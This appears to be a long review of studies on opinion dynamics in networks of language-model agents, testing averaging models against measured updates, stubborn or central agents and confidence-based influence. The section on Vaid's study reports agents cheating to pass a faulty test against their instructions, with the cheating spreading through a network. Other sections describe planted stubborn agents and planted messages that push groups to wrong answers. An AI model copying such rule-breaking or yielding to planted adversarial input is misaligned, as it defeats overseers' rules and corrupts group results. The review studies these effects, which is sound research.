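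Three agents in a one-way ring diagnosed ten cases from lists of symptoms, with five rounds of revision and three discussions per case. The researchers scored each equation on how well it predicted the changes between rounds, so a forecast of no change earned little credit. By this measure, the classical models did poorly even on the discussions used for fitting, with an average R² of 0.12 to 0.37. For new discussions, the researchers fitted the equations to two discussions of a case and predicted the third:

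| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor clearly helps for only one of the three language models. For gpt-oss-20b, the negative R² means the equation predicted worse than the average change would have. But the averaging models also explain very little of how any of these language models changed its answers.

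The anchor may also come from the prompts rather than from training. Every prompt restated the symptoms, so an agent rereading them may have been drawn towards the diagnosis they suggested. This pull would help evidence survive the discussion, as would the database log in agent C's context. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not find them inside the models.

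### One exchange at a time

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single updates rather than fitting equations to whole discussions. Eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters gave their confidence in 45 claims: 15 true, 15 popular myths and 15 unsettled. Each prompt presented one of seven confidence levels, from 5% to 95%, as the model's own earlier answer, followed by another participant's estimate, also at one of seven levels. The model then gave an updated answer.

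Dhayalkar calculated the new confidence from the probabilities the model gave to every possible two-digit answer, which avoids the randomness of generating text. The total was 73,080 measurements, covering four wordings of the peer's message and control runs with no peer.

The *realised weight* is the fraction of the distance to the peer's opinion that the model moves:

realised weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion)

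If a model at 50% reads a peer at 80% and moves to 65%, it has moved halfway to the peer, so the realised weight is 0.5. If it moves to 86%, it has moved past the peer, and the weight is 1.2. If it moves to 44%, it has moved away from the peer, and the weight is −0.2. Averaging allows only weights between 0 and 1, which keep the new opinion within the range of the two original ones.

| Model | Outside the range | Outside the range, against the model's own drift | Away from the peer | Average drift on true claims | Average drift on false claims |
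|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 68% | 38% | 22% | +23 points | +25 points |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 47% | 10% | 19% | +10 | +10 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 22% | 9% | 8% | 0 | −7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 38% | 13% | 22% | +7 | −3 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 34% | 8% | 13% | +10 | −2 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 38% | 5% | 24% | +11 | −4 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 41% | 4% | 14% | +19 | −9 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 35% | 9% | 5% | +5 | −8 |

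The drift columns show how the average of two agents' opinions changes when each reads the other's. Equal-weight averaging would leave this average unchanged.

The models also changed their answers when asked to reconsider without hearing from a peer. The third column therefore counts only updates that left the range in the direction opposite to that change. These make up at most 13% of updates for seven of the eight models, so much of the departure from averaging looks like the same drift that appears in whole discussions.

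Dhayalkar describes the negative weights as active repulsion from the peer, but drift towards a prior can produce them too. Suppose a model at 50% gives a weight of 0.1 to a peer at 80%, 0.2 to a prior of 20% and the rest to its own opinion. It moves to 47%, which gives a realised weight of −0.1, even though the peer pulled it upwards. Dhayalkar proves that no table of positive weights on the two agents can reproduce such a move. Positive weights can reproduce it if the table has an extra column for the prior.

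The share of updates outside the range also depends on how small an overshoot counts. In a seventh of the combinations, the two opinions are equal, so any change leaves the range. Pokharel and Dantu found that, with a threshold of two percentage points, about 75% of discussions left the range of the initial opinions for all three of their models. With a threshold of ten points, the figure was 77% for Llama-3.1-70B but about 25% for the other two.

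Leaving the range of initial opinions can be justified. Suppose two agents start from even odds and each reaches 70% using independent evidence. Their combined evidence justifies 84%, but an averaging model would keep them at 70%. In one of Pokharel and Dantu's discussions, Llama agents all started near 60% on the correct diagnosis and rose to 93%. But those agents had all seen the same symptoms, so their agreement did not justify so large an increase.

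The wording of peers' messages also mattered, whereas the DeGroot model gives a link the same weight whatever the message says. Dhayalkar turned the measured updates into a lookup table and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average final confidence was 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure, although the peers' reported estimates followed the same rule in both cases.

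### Did the network matter?

Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour per round. The gap between the most and least confident agents widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, which cannot happen under DeGroot averaging.

Averaging predicted the next round tolerably well, with 1.3 to 4 times the error of the lookup table. It failed to predict the final result because it kept the group near its starting average, while the real agents moved away from it. When Qwen2.5-3B agents discussed a myth, their confidence in it fell, but averaging predicted that it would rise.

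Changing the network between a complete graph, a ring, a star and a small-world graph (mostly local links with a few long-distance ones) altered a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by up to 82 points. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended with 14% confidence in the false claims, and groups of Gemma-3-4B with 79%. In the simulations, network connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average.

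This is weaker evidence against the importance of networks than the paper's title suggests. If starting opinions are unrelated to position in the network, the DeGroot model also predicts the same average result on every graph, because a hub is as likely to start high as low. The graph determines whose opinion counts, so it affects individual discussions, but this effect can vanish in an average over many discussions. In the classical theory, connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees, not which opinion it agrees on.

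Chataigner and colleagues tested a position's influence by changing one agent's message, but the 12-agent experiment did not. Its groups also had no agent that ignored the others. Dhayalkar added such an agent only in simulations.

The stronger evidence against averaging is that starting opinions sometimes had no effect on final ones. In simulations with the two smallest models, groups that started at an average of 30% finished at the same average as groups that started at 70%. With four of the other models, a ten-point difference at the start shrank to about two to five points by the end.

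### Measurement, model size and correct answers

The studies also differ in what they counted as an opinion and how hard a test they set:

| Study | Models | Subject | What counted as an opinion | Test of the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abedini and colleagues** | Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini | Questions with a correct answer | Probabilities the agents wrote down | Later rounds of the same discussion |
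| **He and colleagues** | Five, including DeepSeek V3 | A fictional person | Positive or negative tone | The rounds used for fitting |
| **Yazici and colleagues** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Debatable topics | Another model's rating of each message | A forecast from assigned weights |
| **Probine and colleagues** | Three, with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Contested public issues | Similarity to texts for and against | New discussions |
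| **Pokharel and Dantu** | Three, with 20 to 70 billion parameters | Medical diagnosis | Probabilities the agents wrote down | New discussions |
| **Dhayalkar** | Eight, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | True, false and unsettled claims | Probabilities of possible answers | Single updates and new groups |

Scores based on text can reflect tone rather than belief. An agent that still favours Bitcoin but starts to mention its risks may appear to have moved towards the other side. When Probine and colleagues rated 100 posts about climate change themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic scores, which were least reliable for sceptical posts. Probabilities avoid this problem, but in Dhayalkar's experiment the peer's message contained a number and no argument, and the model had to answer with only a number. An agent that could see a peer's reasons might respond quite differently.

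It is unclear how far the results for small models apply to the much larger ones in current products. Size alone doesn't predict how a group will behave. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B came to believe the false claims, while groups of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected them, though partly because the smaller model tended to lower its confidence in true claims too. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, had the worst fit of the five models in the experiment about Noah.

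A model's prior knowledge of the subject may matter more. Llama-3.1-8B drifted upwards on true claims and downwards on false ones, so its prior contained real knowledge and drew groups towards the right answer wherever they started. Qwen2.5-0.5B drifted upwards by about the same amount on both, which suggests a tendency to agree with any claim it is given. Averaging may work best when a model has no prior to return to, which would explain the close fit of DeepSeek V3 in the discussion of Noah.

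The website example lies somewhere between these cases. The models did not learn in training what went wrong at this company on this day, but they may have learned which kinds of failure are common and may drift towards those.

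## Does a central or stubborn agent carry a group of language models with it?

A stubborn agent can sway a group of language models, mainly when the other agents receive little input from anyone else. In groups of six, an agent that defended a wrong answer from the hub of a star network turned the others from right to wrong in 65% of the possible cases, compared with 24% when it was at the edge. But in simulations of 10,000 agents, stubborn agents that made up a tenth of the group hardly changed the group's average opinion. Central agents that aren't stubborn have less consistent effects.

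### The predicted share at three positions

Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen model to calculate a stubborn agent's influence centrality, which is the agent's share of the group's final average opinion. This share depends on the agent's position, the number of agents, and two other quantities.

*Peer pull*, ψ, is the share of an ordinary agent's settled opinion that comes from the agents it reads. The rest comes from its own first opinion. Suppose an agent takes 20% of each update from its first opinion, 60% from its current opinion and 20% from others. The weight on its current opinion only slows it down, so it ends up with an even mixture of its first opinion and what it reads, and ψ is 0.5. *Attention*, w, is the stubborn agent's share of what a reader takes from others. The formulas are:

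Hub of a star: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N

All-to-all group: 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

Edge of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

The 1/N in each formula is the contribution of the stubborn agent's own opinion to the group's average, and the rest is its effect on the other agents.

Suppose six agents have a peer pull of 0.5 and equal attention, so that w is 1/5. The stubborn agent's opinion is fixed at 1, and the others' first opinions are 0. If the stubborn agent is the hub, the five outer agents read only it, and each ends at 0.5. The group's average is then (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58.

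In an all-to-all group, the ordinary agents settle at a common opinion b. They take half of it from a mixture in which the stubborn agent has a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary agents 0.8:

b = 0.5 (0.2 + 0.8b), so b = 0.167

The group's average is then 0.31. If the stubborn agent is at the edge of a star, only the hub reads it. The hub settles at h, and the other four outer agents at half of h:

h = 0.5 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5h), so h = 0.125

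The average is 0.23, most of which is the stubborn agent's own opinion.

The next table shows how these shares change with the size of the group, still with a peer pull of 0.5 and equal attention.

| Agents in the group | Hub | All-to-all | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| **6** | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| **8** | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| **50** | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Limit** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

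A stubborn agent keeps its share of influence as the group grows only if it is the hub of a star, because the other agents read nobody else. In an all-to-all group, each new agent gives every reader another agent to read. In a star with the stubborn agent at the edge, each new agent competes with it for the hub's attention. When the hub is the stubborn agent, a new agent reads only the hub and sends messages only to the hub, which ignores them, so the existing readers' opinions aren't affected.

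This result depends on equal attention. An agent persuasive enough to keep a fifth of every reader's attention would retain a share of 0.17 in an infinitely large all-to-all group, and 0.06 from the edge of a star. The edge is still a weak position. In a group of six with a peer pull of 0.5, an edge agent gets a share of only 0.42 even if the hub ignores all the other edge agents, whereas a stubborn hub gets more than half once peer pull exceeds 0.4.

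A source's position affects its final share only because the readers stay anchored to their first opinions. Without anchoring, ψ is 1 and all three formulas give a share of 1, as in the DeGroot model, where position affects only how quickly the readers converge on the source's opinion.

The lead in the website example is closer to the all-to-all case than to the hub of a star, because its three readers, A, B and C, also read one another. The lead itself reads nobody, so if its readers could read only the lead, it would match the stubborn hub.

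### One agent that defends a wrong answer

Abedini and colleagues also tested these predictions on live models. They used the same six models and two kinds of question as when they fitted the equations, with 100 questions of each kind. They placed the agent that defended a wrong answer in a group of six, either at the hub of a star network, at a randomly chosen edge position in the star, or in a network where every agent was connected to every other.

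To measure the stubborn agent's success, they first ran the groups without it and kept only the questions that every ordinary agent answered correctly in the end. On those questions, they counted how many times an ordinary agent was right before the discussion with the stubborn agent and wrong after the last round. They then divided that count by the number of ordinary agents times the number of questions kept. With five ordinary agents and 80 questions, for example, a rate of 0.65 would mean that agents went from right to wrong in 260 of 400 cases.

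The rate counts agents that started out wrong as opportunities, even though they could not be turned from right to wrong, so it slightly understates how often initially correct agents gave way. But it may overstate the effect of the disturbance, because the questions were chosen because one undisturbed run went perfectly, and a second undisturbed run would probably contain some errors.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Predicted share of the group's opinion | Predicted share of the other agents' opinions | Measured rate of turning correct agents wrong |
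|---|---|---|---|
| **Hub** | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **All-to-all** | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| **Edge** | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The close match between the first and last columns is a coincidence. The predictions use an illustrative peer pull of 0.5 and include the stubborn agent's own opinion, which the measured rate excludes.

A hub's share of the group's opinion is also a different quantity from the rate of changed answers. Suppose a reader starts 70% confident in the right answer, with 7.5% on each of four wrong ones, and reads only a hub that is certain of one of the wrong answers. With a peer pull of 0.35, the reader ends at 46% for the right answer and 40% for the hub's, so it keeps its answer. With a peer pull of 0.4, it ends at 42% and 45%, so it switches. In a group of such readers, this increase in peer pull would raise the rate of changed answers from 0 to 1, but the hub's share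 of opinion only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In the experiment, the three positions ranked in the predicted order across the different models, but the rates varied a great deal. In one setting where ordinary agents were moderately stubborn and persuasive, the average rate over the three positions was 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B. Larger groups generally resisted better than smaller ones, and adding agents helped least when the stubborn agent was at the hub, as the formulas predict.

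The stubborn agent has five readers in both the hub and the all-to-all group, so the number of readers doesn't explain the difference between them. In the all-to-all group, each reader also reads four other ordinary agents, most of which probably have the right answer, whereas the readers of a stubborn hub read no other agent. Of the changes to the ordinary agents' prompts, making the agents more persuasive lowered the rate most consistently, although it helped Ministral-3-14B very little.

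These groups abandoned correct answers that they would have given if left alone, which is close to override. But the ordinary agents had learned the answers in training, and none had a document or measurement that the others lacked. Their prompts also specified how readily they should change their answers, so other prompts could produce quite different rates.

### Committed agents in a group of 10,000

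Dhayalkar tested stubborn agents in much larger groups and found that they had little effect. Dhayalkar simulated these groups with the lookup table of measured single updates instead of live models. In each of 30 rounds, every agent read one randomly chosen neighbour. The simulations covered 27 networks with different wiring and varied the share of stubborn agents from 0 to 10%, with their confidence fixed at 95%.

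Raising the share of committed agents to 10% moved the group's final average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeGroot averaging predicts a much larger shift. If each ordinary agent gives half its weight to the neighbour it reads, and one neighbour in ten is committed, each round closes 5% of the gap between the ordinary agents and the committed ones. Thirty rounds would close 79% of the gap, so ordinary agents that start at 50% confidence should end at about 85%.

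Part of the measured shift may come from the committed agents themselves. If the average includes them, replacing a tenth of a group at 45% with agents at 95% raises the average by 5 percentage points without any change in the other agents.

Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a group instead of capturing it. The simulations count as reaching consensus if the standard deviation of the final opinions is below 0.12, and the share of runs that did so fell for all six of these models:

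| Model | Consensus with no committed agents | Consensus with 10% committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 100% | 0% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 91% | 10% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 91% | 17% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 91% | 26% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 91% | 70% |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 100% | 83% |

Some of this drop may come from the definition. If the ordinary agents agree perfectly at 50% while the committed tenth stays at 95%, the standard deviation of the whole group is 0.135, so the run fails the test even though the committed agents haven't divided anyone else. Polarisation, defined as having more than a fifth of the agents at each end of the scale, also didn't increase in the Qwen2.5-3B groups, which would fit the ordinary agents staying together and leaving the committed ones isolated. The committed agents clearly failed to win over the group, but it is less clear whether they divided the other agents.

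### Why one agent in six can do more than a thousand in 10,000

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Abedini and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn agents** | One of six | Up to 1,000 of 10,000 |
| **Their positions** | Hub, edge or all-to-all | Scattered through the network |
| **What readers saw** | Arguments for an answer | A confidence level in a fixed sentence |
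| **The stubborn agents' position** | A wrong answer | 95% confidence, on what Dhayalkar calls the true side |
| **Ordinary agents** | Live models, the smallest with 14 billion parameters | Updates fitted to models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| **Result measured** | Agents turned from right to wrong | The group's average confidence and agreement |

How often agents read a stubborn agent could explain much of the gap. An outer agent in a star reads the stubborn hub every round, whereas a simulated agent reads a committed one in about one round out of ten. An example with invented numbers shows how the same way of updating can produce a takeover in one case and not in the other. Suppose each agent gives a weight of 0.3 to whichever agent it reads, 0.15 to the model's prior and the rest to its own current opinion. If it always reads a stubborn agent, its long-run opinion is two-thirds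 the stubborn agent's and one-third the prior. If only one in ten of the agents it reads is stubborn, the stubborn agents' share is one-sixth.

A simulation that did vary the positions of committed agents supports this explanation. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 10,000 agents in which pairs try to choose the same word out of two. The agents base their choices on their last five encounters, following rules that earlier researchers extracted from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All agents start with one word, except a committed minority that always uses the other.

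The researchers looked for the smallest committed minority that overturned the established word in half of the runs. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median size of this minority was 3% of the group when its members were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. Dhayalkar's maximum of 10% falls between the first two figures. In a network with more evenly spread links, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, so position mattered less.

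The size of the minority needed to overturn an established word also depended on the models' preferences. When any agent could meet any other, it took a committed minority of about 44% to overturn the word that QwQ-32B groups favoured, compared with 23% for the less favoured word. In a few cases, agents abandoned the established word without any committed minority.

A stubborn minority can more easily get a group to adopt its word than to give up a fact. Neither word is correct and agents score points for matching, so an agent that often meets committed agents benefits from copying them.

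The other differences in the table could also matter, but neither experiment isolates them. An argument can give an agent a reason to change its position, which a bare number can't. Stubborn agents can also shift a group less if the model already favors their position. Dhayalkar measured the updates in single exchanges, so the simulated committed agents couldn't answer an objection or add a new argument in a later round.

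### When someone argues the other side

The experiments in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) use live models and written arguments in larger networks. The researchers took five networks of 18 to 42 Twitter accounts, kept only who followed whom, and replaced the accounts with language models. The most-followed agent argued for a policy statement over ten rounds and never changed its view. After each round, the researchers measured the other agents' support from the probabilities that the model gave to seven possible answers.

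In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the other agents moved towards the persuader by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the densest network, between 22% and 52% did. These ranges cover four models from OpenAI and Google.

When the researchers added a second persuader that argued the opposite, the share of agents that moved towards the first fell to between 37% and 55% in the sparser networks. On most topics, the group's average now finished close to the opinion the model gave when asked on its own. This would be expected if the two persuaders roughly cancelled out, leaving the model's prior to determine the average.

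The effect of an opponent fits the difference between the hub and the all-to-all group in the experiment by Abedini and colleagues. A stubborn agent has much more influence when nobody contradicts it. The effect of density is harder to interpret because the researchers set the other agents' initial support according to how close they were to the persuader. Denser links may therefore have changed the agents' initial support as well as whom they read. The persuader was also always the most-followed agent, so the experiment can't show how much influence a less-followed persuader would have had.

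### Central agents that can change their minds

A central position may give little influence to an agent that isn't stubborn. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) put 36 agents in a network and had them choose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. If all of them agreed, each earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other one. Otherwise, they earned nothing. In one version, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue.

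Groups running on six open models reached agreement in 26 of 180 such games, always on blue. In comparable experiments with people, well-connected minorities were more successful. The central agents in this game read many neighbours, most of which preferred blue, and they gained more from giving way than from holding out. Across all versions of the game, groups agreed less often when their agents went against the majority of their neighbours more often.

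The five central agents may have had more influence than poorly connected ones would have had, but still too little to win over 31 opponents. Jones and colleagues didn't test a minority of five poorly connected agents, so the game doesn't show that central positions are useless.

Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong effect from a hub that wasn't stubborn. A message planted with the hub had larger effects than one planted with an outer agent, even though the hub wrote its own answers afterward. The outer agents read only the hub. Because the researchers wrote the message in advance, the effect can't come from the hub writing more persuasively than other agents would.

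Their comparison of networks supports the same conclusion. Planted messages generally changed more decisions in chains and rings, where agents read few others, than in all-to-all groups and other well-connected networks. Reading messages from several agents seems to weaken the effect of a planted one, even when its author isn't at the centre.

A hub that reads the other agents' verdicts before it decides has a different kind of power. In the star network that Han and colleagues built, the hub read six verdicts, spoke last, and persuaded no other agent, so the question is whether it used those verdicts well.

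In one test, the hub and some of the outer agents ran on the weaker model GPT-3.5, and the remaining outer agents ran on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agents were right 77% of the time and the outer GPT-3.5 agents 73%. Even after reading six other verdicts, the hub was right 77% of the time, the same as a single GPT-4o agent. When the researchers swapped the two models, the hub's accuracy rose to 82%.

The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81% of the verdicts from agents running the same model, but with 69% of the more accurate verdicts from GPT-4o. Han and colleagues suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. However, priors shared by copies of the same model could produce the same pattern.

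Groups without a hub were about as accurate as those with one. Seven GPT-4o agents reached 79% accuracy in a ring and 85% in an all-to-all group, while a star of GPT-4o agents reached 82%. The ring took about five rounds to agree and the all-to-all group just over three, while the star ran for only one. Standard errors were as high as nine percentage points, so these differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

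All three groups used a formula that favoured each agent's own verdict over its neighbours'. With the formula set to ignore neighbours completely, all-to-all groups still agreed in about three rounds. The models could see their neighbours' reports in their prompts, which probably influenced their verdicts before the formula was applied. Setting an agent's weight to zero in a formula therefore doesn't remove its influence if other agents can read its reports.

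### Copying what a neighbour does

A stubborn agent can also change what the others do, and it may not need a central position to do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 agents that worked on programming problems. One of the automated tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

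Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The planted cheater had six neighbours, like every other agent. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

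A single example of cheating could be enough to spread it, because the example gave other agents working code for a test that honest code couldn't pass. Under averaging, one cheater among six neighbours would have little weight, and the honest majority would hold each reader back from cheating. Seeing honest agents fail also encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, while none did after seeing an empty record.

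Objections slowed the spread of cheating, much as an opposing persuader slowed the spread of opinions in the policy discussions. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

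These figures measure what the agents did, not what they believed. An agent can copy a neighbour's code while still thinking that the rule forbids it, and Vaid didn't ask the agents in these networks what they thought was right. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, which suggests that they had picked up a method for one test rather than a lasting view about cheating. But in another of Vaid's experiments, agents first saw a cheat that the record marked as accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

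## When all agents can read one another, who gains influence, and do they have better evidence?

When all agents can read one another, the more confident agents and those that change their answers least tend to have the most influence. These agents are right somewhat more often than the others, so following them helps a little on some questions, but an agent can be confident and firm without good evidence. Even in a game with no correct answer, larger language models got smaller ones to adopt their choice in most runs.

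### Five agents without a hub

Bause and colleagues had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with every agent reading all the others. They used 300 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 questions about common sense. The groups ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models. In some groups all five agents had the same instructions, while in others each had its own role, field of expertise or writing style.

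Every agent gave a probability for each option. The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equations to each question separately and calculated how much each agent's first opinion contributed to the group's final average. One agent or a small subset usually contributed most of that average, although no agent had a special position. The paper shows this concentration in plots of individual questions but gives no overall figure, so its typical strength is unknown.

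To find out which agents dominated, the researchers measured each agent's confidence before the discussion. An agent scores 0 if it gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability. With ten options, an agent that gives one option 90% and splits the rest evenly among the others scores 0.76. If it gives that option 50% instead, it scores 0.22. An agent's score relative to the second most confident agent's score predicted its influence better than its score alone.

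A statistical model using confidence, competence, agreement with the group and similar measures explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It also predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential in its group. If each agent counted as a separate case, always answering "no" would already be 80% accurate.

The most influential agents were also the most strongly anchored to their first opinions. This is partly because an agent's influence is calculated by multiplying its anchoring by a measure of how far its opinion spreads. Suppose two agents read only each other, and one draws 40% of each update from its first opinion while the other draws 10%. The more anchored agent has 83% of the influence, whatever they discuss.

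The instructions may have strengthened the link between an agent's confidence and its tendency to keep its answer. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its answer if it believed the answer was correct, so an agent that started out confident had little reason to change it.

### Is the confident agent really persuading the others?

Confident agents could also score highly on influence without having persuaded anyone. In the earlier example, three agents all drifted to their model's usual answer of 80%, but the fitted weights attributed most of the influence to the agent that started at 90%.

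The same could have happened here, since all the agents in a group ran on the same model and shared its prior. Bause and colleagues could have tested whether the others followed the confident agent by planting a different message with it, but they did not.

There is some evidence that drift was not the only cause. An agent's assigned role changed how much weight the other agents gave it, and the effect was similar across the three models. The roles ranged from an excellent mathematician to a "rookie" who always makes mistakes. Bause and colleagues suggest that agents respond to how confident a peer sounds. However, the rookie role probably changes the quality of an agent's arguments as well as its tone.

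### Confidence and competence

Bause and colleagues define an agent's competence on a question as the probability it gives to the right answer before the discussion. On the exam questions, more confident agents were clearly more competent. Competence was less consistently linked to influence. When the agents had different roles, competence was among the strongest predictors of which agent would dominate. When they had different writing styles, more competent agents still tended to have more influence, but the researchers describe this link as less prominent than the link between anchoring and influence.

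The groups' accuracy indicates more directly whether influence went to the right agents. The researchers compared each group's final answer with the answer that a plain average of the five first opinions would have given. They tested twelve combinations of model and instructions on each set of questions.

| Questions | Average gain from discussion | Combinations in which discussion did better |
|---|---|---|
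| **MMLU-Pro** | 2.1 percentage points | 12 of 12 |
| **BBQ** | 0.8 | 9 of 12 |
| **Common sense** | 0.1 | 5 of 12 |

Most of the individual gains were within the margin of error, but twelve gains out of twelve are unlikely to be due to chance. So concentrated influence did a little better than equal influence on exam questions, but it made no difference on common-sense questions.

### When does it pay to follow one agent?

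Suppose the website has gone down again, and five agents consider three causes. Agent C is 90% sure that the database failed and gives 5% to each of the other causes. The other four each give 60% to the network, 20% to the database and 20% to a faulty software release. A plain average gives the network 49% and the database 34%, so the group would blame the network. If everyone follows C, the group would blame the database with 90% confidence.

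The Brier loss measures how accurate such probabilities are. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each cause and the true value, which is 1 for the real cause and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| | The database failed, so C is right | The network failed, so C is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights** | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **Everyone follows C** | 0.015 | 1.72 |

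Following C gains 0.69 when C is right and loses 1.31 when C is wrong, so it helps on balance only if C is right in more than about 66% of such disagreements. If only the cause the group names counts, 50% is enough. Following an agent that is right six times in ten when it says 90% would improve the group's answers but make the group's stated confidence much less accurate.

Bause and colleagues give a general condition for a group to have a lower Brier loss than its best member:

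gain from specialisation + diversity > cost of following the wrong agent

The gain from specialisation is how much better the best agent for each question does, on average, than the agent that is best overall. It is zero if the same agent is best every time. Diversity is how far the agents' probabilities lie from the group's average, weighted by influence. It lowers the group's loss, because the loss of the group's average equals the agents' average loss minus the diversity. The extra loss from following the wrong agent is the gap between the influence-weighted average loss and the loss of the best agent for that question.

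Suppose we extend the website example so that each of the five agents is the expert on a different fifth of the questions. In its own field, an agent does as well as C did when C was right, with a loss of 0.015. Outside its field, it leans towards the same wrong answer as the other three non-experts, with a loss of 1.04. Each agent's average loss is therefore 0.835, and the gain from specialisation is 0.82.

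If the group always adopts one agent's opinion outright, it has no diversity to lower its loss. Each time it picks a non-expert, the loss rises by 1.025. It beats its best member if it picks the expert more than 20% of the time, the rate a random choice would achieve. Equal weights are harder to beat because they keep a diversity of 0.13 and have a loss of 0.70. To beat them, the group must pick the expert about a third of the time.

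The condition is a rearrangement of the two losses, so it holds exactly when the group beats its best member, and it can't predict in advance whether that will happen. Checking it also requires the right answers, which a group doesn't have while it is working. The condition is useful for showing what a designer could change. Five copies of one model with the same document have little specialisation to gain from, but agents with different documents may have a lot, provided the group can tell whose document matters.

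### Influence when no answer is correct

In most experiments, an agent that gains influence may have had better arguments. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by having 24 agents choose among three meaningless five-letter labels, such as "fmhja". In each interaction, a program picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker named one label, which replaced the oldest of the 20 labels in the listener's memory. The prompt listed the stored labels and didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing.

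Eight agents ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same family. At the start, each agent's memory held only the label assigned to its model, so the label the whole group eventually adopted showed which model had the most influence. The researchers rotated the labels among the models and ran 108 trials for each of seven families, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen 3.5.

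The strongest model's label won most often in every family, and the medium model's label came second. In a simpler version with two labels and twelve agents of each model, the larger model won between 67% and 83% of runs:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Runs won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
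| **Qwen 3.5 122B** | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

When the researchers mixed three models of nearly the same size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, not far from the one-third expected by chance for each.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly each model favours the majority in its memory. If a label makes up a share m of a two-label memory, they describe the chance that the agent says it as

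m + w m (1 − m)(2m − 1)

where w is the model's "assertion strength". An agent with w at 0 repeats labels in proportion to its memory. With 60% of its memory on one label, it says that label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with a w of 2.52, says it 72% of the time, and the largest, with 3.44, says it 77% of the time. A model with a high w keeps repeating its own label while other labels are slowly entering its memory, and its listeners store what it says.

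This resembles the link between influence and resistance to change in the all-to-all debates, but no one scripted these agents to resist change. The large models' agents also picked up other labels early, but they gave up less of their own than the small models' agents did, and that difference was enough to decide the outcome of most runs.

The explanation is less well supported than the result. The researchers estimated w from the same runs it was meant to explain, and for the models available only through an online service, the estimates didn't distinguish large models from medium ones. Their equation for the whole group also assumes that a label always spreads with the strength of the model that introduced it, but a large model that has picked up a small model's label repeats it as firmly as its own. When the researchers allowed for this, the equation no longer predicted which label would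 win.

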